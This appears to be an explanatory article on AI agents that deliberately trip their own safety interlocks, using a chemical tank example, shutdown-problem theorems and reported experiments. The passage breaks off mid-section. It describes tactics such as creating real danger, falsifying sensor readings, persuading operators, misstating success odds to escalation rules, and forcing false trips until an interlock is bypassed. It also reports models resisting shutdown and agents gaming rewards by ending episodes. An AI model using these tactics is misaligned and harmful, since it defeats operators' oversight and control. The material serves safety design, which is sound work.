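# AI agents that deliberately trigger their own safety interlocks

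## What does it mean for an agent to trigger its own safety interlock?

A safety interlock is a device or rule that forces a system into a safer condition when a specified danger signal appears. Chemical plants, lifts, nuclear reactors and, lately, AI systems have them. Engineers usually assume that the supervised machine has no preference about whether the interlock fires. An AI agent, a program that pursues a task through a chain of its own actions, may violate that assumption. If the agent can influence the danger signal and prefers what follows a stop to carrying on, it can trigger the interlock on purpose. "Prefers" here means only that the agent picks that outcome when it has the choice, whether or not it has feelings. People have done this too, and one well-documented case comes from motor racing.

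At the Singapore Grand Prix in September 2008, the Renault driver Nelson Piquet Jr. crashed at the exit of Turn 17 on lap 14. The crash left debris across the track, so officials sent out the safety car, which keeps the cars in a slow line while marshals clear a hazard. Under the rules of the time, drivers could not enter the pits until every car had lined up behind it. Renault's other driver, Fernando Alonso, had started 15th with fuel for only 14 or 15 laps, and the team had already called him in on lap 12. Once the track was clear, most of his rivals went in to refuel, which moved Alonso up to fifth. Everyone ahead of him still had a long stop to make or a penalty to serve, and he won the race.

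The World Motor Sport Council (2009), in *Full detailed WMSC 'Singapore-gate' verdict*, found that Piquet had crashed deliberately to bring out the safety car. It found that he had planned the crash with the engineering director, Pat Symonds, and the team principal, Flavio Briatore. Briatore denied this. Piquet said Symonds showed him a map of the circuit and chose Turn 17 because the cranes could not reach it quickly. The Council accepted that Alonso knew nothing of the plan.

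The safety response worked as designed. Wreckage lay on a street circuit with concrete walls, so slowing the field was right. But a safety car only protects against collisions. It also reshuffles the race, and a team that knew the pit rule could work out beforehand who would gain. Felipe Massa dropped out of the points after a botched stop under that safety car and lost the championship by one point. He is suing for £64 million, arguing that the sport's leaders knew of the plan during the season, which they deny. On 2 and 3 February 2027, the UK Supreme Court will hear their attempt to block a trial, according to Nichol (2026), *Date set for appeal in £64 million Felipe Massa court case*.

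### From sensor to safe state

In a hypothetical plant, a steel tank holds a liquid that gives off vapour as it warms. An AI controller sets the heater, the feed pump and a vent valve, and normally keeps the pressure near 6 bar. A high-pressure interlock protects the tank, using its own pressure sensor and a logic unit separate from the AI controller. When the pressure reading exceeds 10 bar, the logic unit cuts the current to the actuators, the parts that do the physical work. The heater turns off, and springs close the feed valve and open an emergency vent. The tank cools and the pressure falls, leaving the plant in its safe state: cold, isolated and vented. Each firing of the interlock is called a trip. An operator in the control room can also cause the same shutdown by pressing a red button.

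Real plants follow this pattern. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, describes protective systems as consisting of sensors, logic and actuators, and says they should be sufficiently independent of the control system. It distinguishes a trip, which acts after the plant has passed a set limit, from an interlock in the narrow sense, which blocks a dangerous command before anyone can carry it out. Both are safety interlocks in the broad sense.

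HSE also advises that trips should not reset themselves without good justification. A latching trip stays in force until someone authorised resets it, and on the tank only the shift supervisor has the reset key. AIChE, the chemical engineers' institute, defines an emergency trip button as a hard-wired button that latches, holding the trip position once someone pushes it. To guard against a single faulty sensor, a plant can fit three and trip when two of them indicate danger, which is a form of k-out-of-n voting. Maintenance staff who need the trip out of the way use a bypass, which disables the interlock temporarily or permanently. HSE wants plants to authorise, record and review bypasses.

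Designers tend to favour shutting down. HSE recommends actuators that move to the tripped position when they lose signal or power, so a cut wire shuts the tank down even if the pressure is fine. A shutdown when there is no danger is called a spurious trip. The owner loses some production, but a broken wire cannot leave the tank unprotected.

Much simpler machines involve the same tradeoff. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous systems, describes how Washington's transit authority long left its escalator stop buttons unpublicised because it feared pranksters would press them and make riders fall. The authority ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. Making a stop easier to trigger in an emergency also makes it easier to trigger needlessly. Operators can tolerate needless stops as long as they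 come from broken wires and the occasional prankster. A controller that benefits from stops is a harder case, because it runs all day and may well have learned where the limit is.

### The same parts in software

In software interlocks, the sensor is often a program that reads text, and the actuator is another program that withholds something. The simplest actuator is a shutdown script, a few lines of code that switch the model off. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which models worked through mathematics problems and used a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, the model received a notice that its next use of the command would run the shutdown script. The model could then deliberately switch itself off just by requesting the next problem.

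The guardrails in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) are filters between an agent and its tools. They intercept each tool call before it runs and pass it, block it or send back corrective feedback. If the agent uses up its retries without fixing the violation, the guardrail permanently blocks the call and alerts a human. An agent could therefore trigger the alert deliberately by leaving the violation unfixed on every retry.

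Another kind of filter switches models. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch for restricted biology requests and harmful outputs. When one fires, the request goes from Fable 5 to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. The safe state here is the weaker model, but it can also be a pause. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, if a user has turned automatic switching off, the conversation halts instead. These classifiers read outputs as well as requests, so the supervised model writes part of what they check.

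Then there is escalation, which means handing a decision to a human or a higher authority instead of acting. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) defines it as a pause that the agent starts, on its own assessment of the situation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the rule as a formula. The agent escalates exactly when at least one of these holds:

- *p* < *τ*, where *p* is the estimated chance of success and *τ* a confidence threshold;
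- the action belongs to a set of irreversible actions;
- the cost exceeds *B*, the amount the agent may spend on its own authority.

The rule is sensible for an agent that reports honestly, but an agent that would rather hand the job over can manipulate every term. It can understate *p*, choose an irreversible step where a reversible one would do, or draw up a plan that costs slightly more than *B*. When the agent estimates its own *p*, it controls the value that the rule checks, whereas the tank's pressure sensor is outside the controller.

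Safe states are also less clearly defined in software, where a halted agent leaves behind tasks it has scheduled and instructions it has sent. The EU's AI Act requires that an overseer be able to halt a high-risk system "in a safe state", but Perez points out that such rules rarely specify what counts as one.

### What counts as an induced trip

An induced trip is one that the supervised agent caused on purpose. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, whose work Thorstad examines, models this with an agent that faces a shutdown button and has three options. If it leaves the button alone, someone presses it with probability *g*. It can act to prevent the press, which lowers the probability to *f*, or press the button itself, which raises the probability to *h*, so *f* < *g* < *h*. For example, if the tank trips on 1% of ordinary shifts, a controller that deliberately raises that to 90% is pressing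 the button. An agent that prefers being shut down to continuing is a shutdown-seeking agent, and in Thornley's model it reliably presses the button.

Whether anything is wrong depends on how and why the agent changed the probability of a trip, not only on the change itself. For example, a controller that holds the pressure very steady also lowers that probability, but this is just good operation.

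Disabling an interlock has the opposite effect from triggering it. Koen Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) studies agents that accept a stop button. Its model agent can press the button with one action and disable it completely with another. On the tank, pressing the button leaves the vessel cold, while disabling it leaves the vessel hot, with nothing to stop the pressure from climbing past 10 bar. Holtman's agent has no reason to use resources on either action, because neither gives it extra utility. Designs that give an agent exactly as much utility for being shut down as it would have expected from continuing are called utility indifference.

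In one real incident, an attempt to disable a safety interlock accidentally triggered it. In 2017, as Perez recounts, investigators found malware in a Saudi petrochemical plant that attackers had built to reprogram the safety controllers. They found it only because it had shut the plant down.

An agent can also avoid shutdown without touching the interlock. Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* (2023) describes an agent that obeys every stop instruction but makes itself indispensable, so that a careful human would not want to give one. For example, the tank's controller might make the whole site depend on the tank's heat. Such an agent is trying to keep running, so tripping its own interlock would defeat its purpose.

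Accidental trips are harder to tell apart from deliberate ones because they can leave the same traces. A controller that overshoots to 10.2 bar by mistake produces the same pressure curve as one that does it on purpose. The Singapore crash raised the same problem. Rumours began soon after the race, but the FIA, the sport's governing body, concluded that it lacked the evidence for a detailed investigation. The car's data later showed Piquet back at full throttle while his wheels were spinning, when a driver would normally ease off, but the stewards would not have found the data conclusive alone. The case opened only after Piquet gave a statement in return for immunity. With software, engineers can sometimes also rerun the controller from the same starting point, change only what it gains from a stop, and see whether it still overshoots.

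One awkward case for the definition is a deliberate trip that everyone should welcome. Suppose a weld starts to leak through no fault of the controller, and the controller fires the trip at once. Thornley's conditions for a well-behaved agent require that it neither prevent nor cause the button being pressed. Thorstad drops the ban on causing, because encouraging shutdown may be desirable when the agent's actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe. That seems right for the leaking weld. But without the ban, only the general requirement that the agent pursue its goals competently counts against a controller that caused the leak itself. The troubling trips are those where the agent created or made up the danger, or would have wanted the stop even without any danger.

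### Three ways to fire the tank's trip

A controller may have an incentive to reach the safe state, for instance because a stop ends a run in which it is losing points. It could then trigger the interlock by creating a real dangerous condition, falsifying the reading, or persuading the person who holds the switch to use it.

An agent can trigger its interlock by **creating the danger** the interlock guards against. The controller turns the heater up and holds the vent valve shut. The pressure climbs from 6 bar past 10, the sensor measures it correctly and the trip fires. Piquet used this method, and so did whoever drained the turbine oil at the Belgian nuclear plant Doel 4 in 2014. Better sensors do not help, because even three accurate sensors would all show the same high pressure. HSE asks designers to make control systems prevent or verify operator commands that might set off the protective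 system, but in the tank example the control system itself issues the commands.

This method also relies on the interlock working. If the trip fails, the heater stays on, the vent stays shut and the pressure keeps rising. Suppose the tank's trip fails on one demand in a hundred. HSE classes a protective system as low-demand if the plant calls on it no more than once a year, and at one demand a year the chance of a failed trip is 1% a year. A controller that forces a trip every week makes 52 demands a year, and the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.99^52, or about 41%.

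**Falsifying the reading.** The tank stays at 6 bar, but the controller makes the trip's sensor report 10.2. It can do this because the sensor is a "smart" instrument whose scale can be changed over the plant network. The logic unit then trips on a false number. The system has lost sensor integrity, the assurance that a reading reflects the real condition and that nobody has altered it. HSE already warns about staff changing the range of such instruments by mistake, and suggests using them without remote setting. The controller avoids the overpressure, though in many plants an abrupt stop is itself dangerous. HSE also recommends comparing the protective system's measurement with the control system's, which here would show 10.2 bar on the first and 6 on the second. An agent that reports a 30% chance of success when its own estimate is 90% similarly falsifies the input to an escalation rule,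 usually with no second measurement to check it against.

The controller can also persuade the operator to stop the process, without touching the valves or the sensor. It might write that the pressure trend looks unfamiliar, that the north flange has a history of leaks, and that a stop would be prudent. Each statement may be true. Where a safety function depends on an operator acting, HSE counts that person as part of the safety system and assumes that they fail to act correctly about one time in ten, or one in a hundred with exceptional care. Those figures cover failures to stop when necessary. HSE gives no matching figure for operators who are persuaded to make a needless stop, and a good operator, trained to stop when in doubt, may be the easiest to persuade.

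Whoever holds the switch can be surprisingly easy to fool. Perez cites a deployed AI agent that shut itself down and deleted its files for a stranger who had merely changed his display name to match the owner's. A human reviewer can be just as dependent on what an agent supplies. In *Think Before You Act* (2026), an agent that escalates sends its overseer a description of the intended action, the rule that applied and its own reasoning, so the agent produces most of the reviewer's case file. In the tank example, by contrast, an investigator would find a sound vessel at 6 bar, accurate instruments and an operator who chose to press the button.

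## When would an agent want to be stopped?

An agent has a reason to trigger its own interlock when it expects to do better after a stop than by carrying on, even if it doesn't value the stop itself. The gain usually comes from something the stop ends or sets in motion. People have already exploited alarms and shutdowns for several gains of this kind.

### What a stop can bring

The simplest reason for an agent to want to be stopped is to escape a task that leaves it worse off. On the morning of 16 December 2013, Harvard University received emailed bomb threats against four of its buildings. Nobody found any explosives. The Boston radio station WBUR (2013) reported that a student had allegedly admitted sending the emails because he wanted to get out of a final. The Las Vegas Sun, citing an FBI affidavit, reported that he sent them about half an hour before the exam and was at the exam building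 when the alarm sounded at nine. He needed to empty only that building, but the emails challenged the reader to guess which of the four held the bombs, so the university had to evacuate them all. A trained agent that ends its run early to stop losing points is escaping in the same way.

A stop can also leave an agent in a better position than before, as the safety car did for Renault in Singapore. Suppose a guardrail blocks an agent permanently after three violations, but a restart resets the count to zero. An agent with two violations could then force a restart to get its full allowance back. An agent that wants to hide its earlier actions could benefit if the stop hands its work to a weaker model, which is less likely to notice them. The tank's operators might also bypass the limit on heating rate when they restart it by hand. If they still follow the controller's advice, the controller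 can heat the tank faster than it could before the trip.

Stopping something that other people need gives an agent leverage. In January 2001, during California's electricity crisis, a trader at the energy company Enron phoned a power plant in Las Vegas and asked the staff to "get a little creative" and find a reason to shut it down, though nothing was wrong with it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tapes Reveal Enron's Power Plant Rigging*, a plant employee suggested maintenance, "like a forced outage type thing", and the trader called that a good plan. The 52-megawatt plant was out for several hours the next day, when rolling blackouts hit about half a million Californian homes and businesses.

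Enron had controlled 3,500 megawatts the previous August. A company of that size that withholds 52 megawatts gives up about 1.5% of its output. If it sells the rest at the market price, a price rise of slightly more than 1.5% makes up the lost revenue. An AI agent could use an outage as leverage even without a market. The tank's controller might trip the tank whenever the supervisor refused to raise its pressure limit, until the supervisor gave in.

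Some agents would stop to shift responsibility to a human. Suppose a company deducts 10 points from an agent for each wrong decision and 1 point for each escalation, but nothing more if the human reviewer gets it wrong. An agent that is 80% sure of a decision would lose 2 points on average by deciding, so it escalates, even if the reviewer would be right only 60% of the time. The agent loses fewer points this way, but the company ends up with more mistakes.

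Even an agent that wants to keep running can have a reason to trip its interlock, because people switch off alarms that keep going off for no reason. Early on 9 January 2012, thieves stole a Picasso and a Mondrian from the National Gallery in Athens. Euronews (2021) reported that they had set off the alarm several times before breaking in, and that the guard turned it off. The gallery was also short of guards that night because of a strike. According to a later report in Security Magazine, the alarm already tended to ring for no reason because of dead or missing batteries. An agent would likewise find it easier to discredit an interlock that already had a history of false trips.

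In the tank example, suppose the controller loses 5 points for each needless trip, and the supervisor bypasses the interlock after the third. If running without an interlock earns the controller 40 points, it gains 25 overall, even though it loses points on every trip. So an agent that repeatedly trips its interlock doesn't necessarily want to be off.

### When triggering the interlock pays

A preference for being stopped isn't enough by itself. Triggering the interlock has to be worth the trouble, which depends on five quantities, all as the agent estimates them:

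- *V_P*, the value of what follows a trip;
- *V_U*, the value of continuing without one;
- *g*, the probability of a trip if the agent does nothing;
- *h*, the probability of a trip if it tries to cause one;
- *c*, the cost of trying.

Suppose the tank controller has an hour left in its shift. It loses a point for every minute the pressure is out of range. The expected total is 20 minutes, so *V_U* = −20. A trip ends the scoring, so *V_P* = 0. If the controller does nothing, the chance of a trip is 2%. Turning up the heater raises that to 90% but adds one more minute out of range. So *g* = 0.02, *h* = 0.9 and *c* = 1.

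If it does nothing, the controller expects

*g·V_P* + (1 − *g*)·*V_U* = 0.02 × 0 + 0.98 × (−20) = −19.6.

If it tries to cause a trip, it expects

*h·V_P* + (1 − *h*)·*V_U* − *c* = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−20) − 1 = −3.

Subtracting the first from the second gives a net gain of 16.6 points. In general the difference is (*h* − *g*)(*V_P* − *V_U*) − *c*, so the agent induces a trip when

**(*h* − *g*)(*V_P* − *V_U*) > *c*.**

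With these probabilities and this penalty, the controller gains from a trip whenever *V_P* exceeds *V_U* by more than 1/0.88, or about 1.14 points, even if the shift ahead wouldn't be terrible. An agent that can fire its interlock reliably and with little penalty will do so for a very small advantage.

The net gain depends just as much on what happens after the trip. If the supervisor restarts the tank within minutes and the controller then loses 18 points, *V_P* is −18 instead of 0, and the net gain falls from 16.6 to 0.76. If the controller loses 19 points, there is no net gain.

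The net gain also depends on how the controller causes the trip. Turning up the heater creates a real danger, and the trip might fail. If it fails one time in a hundred and the controller would lose 1,000 points for a burst tank, the risk adds 10 to *c* and the net gain falls to 6.6. If the deduction is 2,000 points, the controller does better to leave the heater alone. But if nobody has included a burst tank in the score, the controller has no reason to avoid the risk, however much the plant's owner would mind.

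Since the values are estimates, an agent can also induce a trip that turns out badly for it. The Harvard student, if the allegation is right, seems to have left many of the consequences out of his estimate. WBUR's *Deferred Prosecution Sought For Harvard Student* (2014) reported that prosecutors offered to eventually drop the charges in exchange for four months of home confinement, 750 hours of community service, restitution and a public apology.

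If the controller instead earns points and expects 20 more if it keeps running, then *V_U* = 20 and *V_P* is still 0. Causing a trip would now change its expected score by 0.88 × (−20) − 1 = −18.6, so it has a reason to prevent trips. If prevention lowers the probability of a trip from *g* to *f*, the agent prevents a trip when (*g* − *f*)(*V_U* − *V_P*) exceeds the points it gives up to do so.

When trips are rare, an agent that wants to be stopped has more reason to interfere with the interlock than one that wants to keep running. If *g* is 2%, preventing every trip gains only 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 points, so an agent that wants to keep running won't give up a whole point to do it. An agent that wants to stop can raise the probability of a trip by 88 percentage points. Prevention becomes worthwhile once the agent learns that a stop is coming. If it can cut *g* from 95% to 5%, prevention gains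 18 points. A test with no shutdown in prospect is therefore better at exposing agents that want to be stopped than agents that don't.

When current AI agents refuse to stop, their stated reasons mostly fit the reversed case. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which turns records of agents at work into shutdown tests, covered seven models and six kinds of shutdown request. Agents that carried on cited doubts about the request's authority, the priority of the task or work that was nearly complete. The model Kimi confirmed that one scheduled shutdown was genuine but still deferred it because it had completed a fix and not yet submitted it. In another test, Kimi treated a shutdown request about its token budget as a reason to work faster. Stated reasons may not be the real causes, but unfinished work is an obvious way for *V_U* to exceed *V_P*.

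The same model can resist a stop under one set of instructions and accept it under another. In the mathematics experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, which Thorstad reviews, the three most capable of thirteen models avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling them to comply with shutdown cut the rate to 0% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 2% for its o3, but only to 72% for xAI's Grok 4. Newer models have since replaced all three.

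### Thornley's theorems

The inequality requires numerical values, which real agents may not have. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proved a related result using only an agent's preferences. It concerns the shutdown button from the previous section, which the agent can leave alone, protect from being pressed or cause to be pressed. Thornley calls this situation a shutdown-influencing state. In such a state, the agent's choice changes only the probability that the button is pressed, not what happens if it is pressed or what happens if it isn't.

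The theorem rests on six assumptions about the agent. A "prospect" here means a set of possible futures with a probability for each.

- Its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is available.
- It looks at least one step ahead, predicts what would follow each action and chooses on that basis.
- It doesn't mind tampering with the button as such. If two histories differ only in whether it tried to manipulate the button, it is indifferent between them.
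- If it is indifferent between two prospects, it doesn't care how a gamble divides probability between them.
- Its preferences are consistent in order: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- It prefers one prospect to another exactly when it would rather have a higher chance of the first and a lower chance of the second.

Under these assumptions, an agent will reliably try to cause a press if it prefers what follows a press, and to prevent one if it prefers what follows no press.

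The idea behind the proof is that an agent that prefers what follows a press (*P*) to what follows if nobody presses (*U*) will choose the action that makes *P* more likely. Leaving the button alone gives *P* with probability *g* and *U* otherwise. Causing a press gives *P* with a higher probability, *h*, so the agent causes the press. The argument needs the assumption about tampering because a press that the agent caused and a press that it left to others are, strictly, different histories, and an agent that minded tampering might rank the first one lower.

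The agent's choice affects only the probability of a press, so the theorem corresponds to the inequality with *c* = 0. Even a slight preference for being stopped is then enough for the agent to make a press more likely.

Thornley's second theorem suggests that it is difficult to build a useful agent that has no preference about being stopped. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and each run, short or long, yields between 0 and 5 of them. This makes 36 possible pairs of one short run and one long run. To be good at its job, the agent must prefer more facts to fewer among runs of equal length. Thornley also assumes completeness, which means that for any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. It follows that the agent can be indifferent in at most 6 of the 36 pairs, so in at least 30 it prefers either the short run or the long one.

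The theorem doesn't determine which way those preferences go. An agent that only counts facts prefers the long run in 15 pairs and the short run in the other 15. It will never face a choice in which carrying on leaves it with fewer facts unless something can take them away. If its designers deduct facts for errors, the same agent could resist a stop when it expects to gain facts by carrying on and cause one when it expects to lose them.

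In a third theorem, Thornley shows that an agent patient enough to accept less now for more later must sometimes be willing to give something up to cause or prevent a later shutdown. The paper's preprint, *The Shutdown Problem*, gives the example of an agent that would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first. That agent will give up the 50 to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from discovering the 101.

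The same logic applies to causing a trip. Suppose the tank's controller loses 1 point now by causing a trip that saves it an expected 17.6 points ten hours later. If it discounts the future by 10% an hour, the later saving is worth about 6.1 points now, so it causes the trip. At 30% an hour, the saving is worth only about 0.5 points, so it doesn't. Discounting the future heavily would keep this controller from using the heater to cause a trip, but would also make it worse at running a plant. Thornley expects the same trade-off in general.

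### What if the agent objects to tampering?

Thorstad disputes the assumption that an agent doesn't mind tampering with the button. Thorstad's example is a dog that has picked up something disgusting on a walk. The dog would rather eat it than not, but drops it when told to. The dog's preference depends on whether it has been told to drop the thing, and Thornley's theorem covers only an agent that nobody has asked to shut down.

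Thorstad therefore adds an earlier step in which a human may request a shutdown. A request can change the agent's choice in two ways. First, people who urgently ask for a stop may know of a danger, so an agent that takes the request seriously as evidence may come to prefer being stopped, even if it is still indifferent to tampering as such. Second, preventing a button press after a request means defying somebody, and an agent that cares about respecting people's wishes isn't indifferent to that. Such an agent violates Thornley's assumption, so the theorem no longer applies to it.

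This reply works well for agents that resist shutdown, but less well for agents that cause one. When a controller trips its own tank's interlock, usually nobody has asked it to stop, and Thorstad allows that without a request an agent may be indifferent between preventing a button press and causing one. The reply could be extended to this case, since an operator who tells the controller to keep the tank running has also made a request, and a controller that respects it has a reason to leave the heater alone. But the controller might not count an automatic trip as disobedience, particularly if its instructions also tell it to put safety first.

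Thornley has considered training agents to dislike tampering but doubts that anyone could rely on the result. One worry is that the dislike would be too narrow. Trainers can penalise an agent whenever it blocks a person's access to the button, until it reliably stops. The agent may then have learned to leave the button alone in general, or only to avoid the particular methods they penalised. Similarly, the tank's controller might learn not to overheat the tank but still be willing to alter the sensor or alarm the operator.

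The dislike might also be too weak. It adds to *c* in the inequality, so a dislike worth 17 points outweighs the controller's net gain of 16.6. It would not be enough on a shift where the controller could lose 200 points and a trip would save it an expected 176.

Thorstad answers that trainers need to instil this specific dislike only if agents are otherwise inclined to cause catastrophes and ignore pleas to stop. An agent can sometimes fail to do what people want without being nearly that dangerous. This answer fits Thorstad's subject, which is whether people could shut down an AI about to cause an existential catastrophe. But a mild preference for stopping and no clear instruction against it would be enough for a controller to trip its interlock needlessly, so Thornley's worries about training seem more serious here than in the cases Thorstad has in mind.

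### How moving the zero can reverse the preference

Whether an agent prefers to be stopped can depend on an arbitrary choice, such as where its designer sets zero on the scoring scale. The tank's controller loses a point for each minute out of range. Another designer might instead award a point for each minute in range. Over a full hour, the two scores differ by 60 whatever the controller does, so they rank all complete hours in the same order.

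A trip breaks the equivalence because it ends the scoring. Under the second scheme, the expected number of good minutes is 40, so *V_U* is 40 instead of −20, while *V_P* is still 0. Causing a trip now changes the controller's expected score by 0.88 × (−40) − 1 = −36.2 points, where the first scheme gave a gain of 16.6. The controller therefore avoids trips under the second scheme, though it sought them under the first, even though the tank and the standard for good control are the same in both.

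Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proved a general result of this kind for AIXI and related agents. AIXI is a mathematically idealized agent that can learn any environment a computer could simulate, although no computer could run AIXI itself. The probabilities it assigns to its next observation may add up to less than 1. For example, it might give one observation a probability of 0.7 and the only other 0.2. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 0.1 as the chance that no observation comes and the agent never acts again, which they call death.

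They showed that, for an agent maximising its expected total reward, this kind of death is equivalent to entering a permanent state in which every reward is zero. Nobody has to choose that value, because a dead agent receives no more rewards, and adding nothing to a total is the same as adding zeros.

If rewards run from 0 to 1, death is the worst possible outcome, so an agent that knows its environment will avoid any action that brings certain, immediate death as long as another action has some value. If all rewards are negative, death is the best possible outcome, and the agent takes a fatal action whenever it has one. Adding the same constant to every reward normally leaves an agent's choices unchanged, but here it can reverse them. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using this as a tripwire that would make an agent destroy itself once it became dangerously capable, but they warn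 that such an agent would itself be a hazard.

A later paper gives an example in which an agent chooses at each step between a safe action with a reward of 1 and a risky action with a reward of 2 but a 50% chance of ending the run before the reward arrives. A reward at step *t* counts for 2^−*t* of its face value. Always choosing the safe action is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. Always choosing the risky action is worth only 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3, because the chance of surviving also halves at each step. If every reward is reduced by 3, the safe action gives −2 and the risky one −1. Always choosing the safe action is then worth −2, and always choosing the risky one is worth −1/3. The agent now does better by risking the end of the run, although the difference between the two rewards is still 1.

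In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Wyeth and Hutter question whether the missing probability means death at all. Hutter also co-wrote the earlier paper. He and Wyeth argue that the missing probability can just as naturally represent ignorance, meaning that some of the agent's hypotheses have stopped making predictions. They know of no strong argument that it tends to match a real chance of death.

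Whether moving the zero reverses the agent's choice depends on how its ignorance is interpreted. Under one interpretation, the agent assumes the worst about whatever it can't predict, which in the example means the lowest payment at every step it can't foresee. Always taking the risky action is then worth 4/3, and always taking the safe one is worth 1. Subtracting 3 from every payment changes these values to −5/3 and −2, so the agent still prefers the risky action. Wyeth and Hutter do not insist on this pessimism, which they say ignorance alone doesn't justify.

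AIXI also differs from a plant controller in what it can learn about stops. Martin and colleagues proved that the longer AIXI survives in a dangerous environment, the more confident it becomes that the environment is safe. It can't learn from its own death, so all its evidence is of survival. A plant controller that comes back after each trip with its records intact can learn which actions cause trips and what happens to its score afterwards.

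The dispute over AIXI's missing probability doesn't affect the tank, where everyone agrees that a trip stops both the process and the scoring. The designer has in effect put a value on standstill without meaning to. A minute of standstill is worth as much as a minute of perfect control if the designer deducts points for bad minutes, but no more than a minute out of range if the designer awards points for good ones.

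## Have AI systems been seen to do this?

AI agents have deliberately lost lives in a video game and made their whole team faint to get out of a cave. Both resemble tripping a safety interlock on purpose, but neither involved one. In a full case, an agent would set off the danger signal of a stop rule that protects somebody or something, because it prefers what happens next. In games and simulations, agents have deliberately set off stop rules that protected nobody. Language models doing office work and programming more often make the opposite mistake of continuing when they should stop.

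### Ending a run to stop losing points

The oldest evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. It usually trains in episodes that end when it finishes, fails or runs out of time. Suppose the agent loses 1 point per step, the goal is 20 steps away, a pool of lava is 3 steps away, and reaching either one ends the episode. Walking to the goal scores −20 and walking into the lava scores −3, so the agent does better in the lava unless reaching the goal earns a bonus of at least 17 points.

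A designer who sets the rewards by hand would probably notice this mistake, but it is easier to miss when a program works out the rewards from examples, as Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) showed in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*. They studied adversarial imitation learning, where an agent learns to copy an expert. A second program, the discriminator, estimates the probability *D* that a step came from the expert rather than the learner, and the learner earns more reward for steps with a higher *D*.

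One common formula gives the learner a reward of log *D* at each step. Since *D* is less than 1, this reward is negative even when the learner imitates well. A learner that copies the expert well for 100 steps, with *D* = 0.9 throughout, scores 100 × log 0.9, or about −10.5. One that falls over after five mediocre steps, with *D* = 0.5, scores higher, at about −3.5.

Falling over scores best because the software counts everything after an episode ends as zero, often without anyone having chosen that value. Martin and colleagues found that AIXI's death is also valued at zero. Another common formula, −log(1 − *D*), is always positive, so the learner instead circles near the expert's path, collecting points, and never finishes the task.

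*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) reduces the problem to a test with three states. The agent can move between two of them until time runs out, or enter the third, which ends the episode. It gains a point for every step in the version called EarlyTerm+, so it should keep moving, but loses a point for every step in EarlyTerm−, so it should end the episode at once.

Freire and colleagues ran three implementations of GAIL, a well-known imitation algorithm. Two matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ but did worse than random moves on EarlyTerm−. The third succeeded on EarlyTerm− but failed on EarlyTerm+. Whether an implementation ended episodes early depended on details of its code.

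Kostrikov and colleagues had already proposed a correction. They treated the end of an episode as an absorbing state, which the agent never leaves, and had the discriminator score it like any other state. If the expert keeps going while the learner keeps ending its runs, the discriminator can distinguish the absorbing state from the expert's behaviour and give it a negative reward. When each later step counts for *γ* times the one before, a reward of *r* per step after the end adds up to *γr*/(1 − *γ*). With *γ* = 0.99, even −0.1 per step adds up to −9.9, whereas the uncorrected software would have counted zero.

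This correction works poorly when an episode can end in more than one way. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, tested it in small grid worlds. In one, the agent has to open a red door and then a blue one, but opening the blue door ends the episode even if the red one is still closed. In another, the episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or touches lava. The corrected algorithm learned poor strategies because the expert's episodes also end, so the ended state looks like the expert's however the agent reached it.

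Jena and colleagues recommend a different reward, log *D* − log(1 − *D*), which can be positive or negative. It did better in their grid worlds, though they averaged only three training runs, and their argument for it assumes a discriminator that never makes a mistake. Kostrikov and colleagues had found that agents trained with the same formula commonly learn to finish early instead of imitating the expert, because at the start of training the discriminator easily detects the learner's clumsy steps, which makes most rewards negative.

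The tank's designer could make the mistake that Jena and colleagues describe by giving the same score to a finished batch and one that trips the interlock. If the controller loses points every minute, and heating the tank past 10 bar takes less time than finishing the batch, the controller will learn to overheat the tank.

Some of the simulated robots in this research have something close to an interlock. Hopper, for example, is a one-legged robot whose episode ends when it gets into a bad pose. If it falls over to stop losing points, it creates the condition that triggers the stop rule, as the tank's controller does when it turns up the heater. The robot doesn't need to understand the rule, because training reinforces whatever ended the losses. Unlike a safety interlock, the rule protects nothing, since a simulated robot can't be hurt. The remedy is to fix the rewards.

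An agent in the Atari game Road Runner did something more like Renault's trick with the safety car. The player is a bird that loses a life if a coyote catches it. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) found that a trained agent got itself killed on the first level so that it could replay the level for points it couldn't otherwise have had, rather than to escape a penalty. The game's designers presumably meant losing a life to be a setback.

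### The Pokémon blackout strategy

In 2025 the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote down a plan of this kind and followed it while trying to play Pokémon Red, an adventure game in which the player's team of creatures fights battles. An Anthropic employee was livestreaming the attempt. Claude received data about the game and an annotated picture of the screen, reasoned in text that viewers could read, and chose which buttons to press. It couldn't keep the whole game in its working memory, so it stored notes in files, and a separate "critic" helped keep it on track.

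While playing Pokémon, Claude got stuck in Mt. Moon, a cave between the early part of the game and Cerulean City. When every creature on the team faints, the player blacks out and wakes up at the last Pokémon Center they visited, a kind of hospital. According to *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?*, Claude lost a battle after about 25 hours in the cave and woke up back on the side where it had entered. It mistakenly concluded that it had already got through the cave, and deleted its notes on the route.

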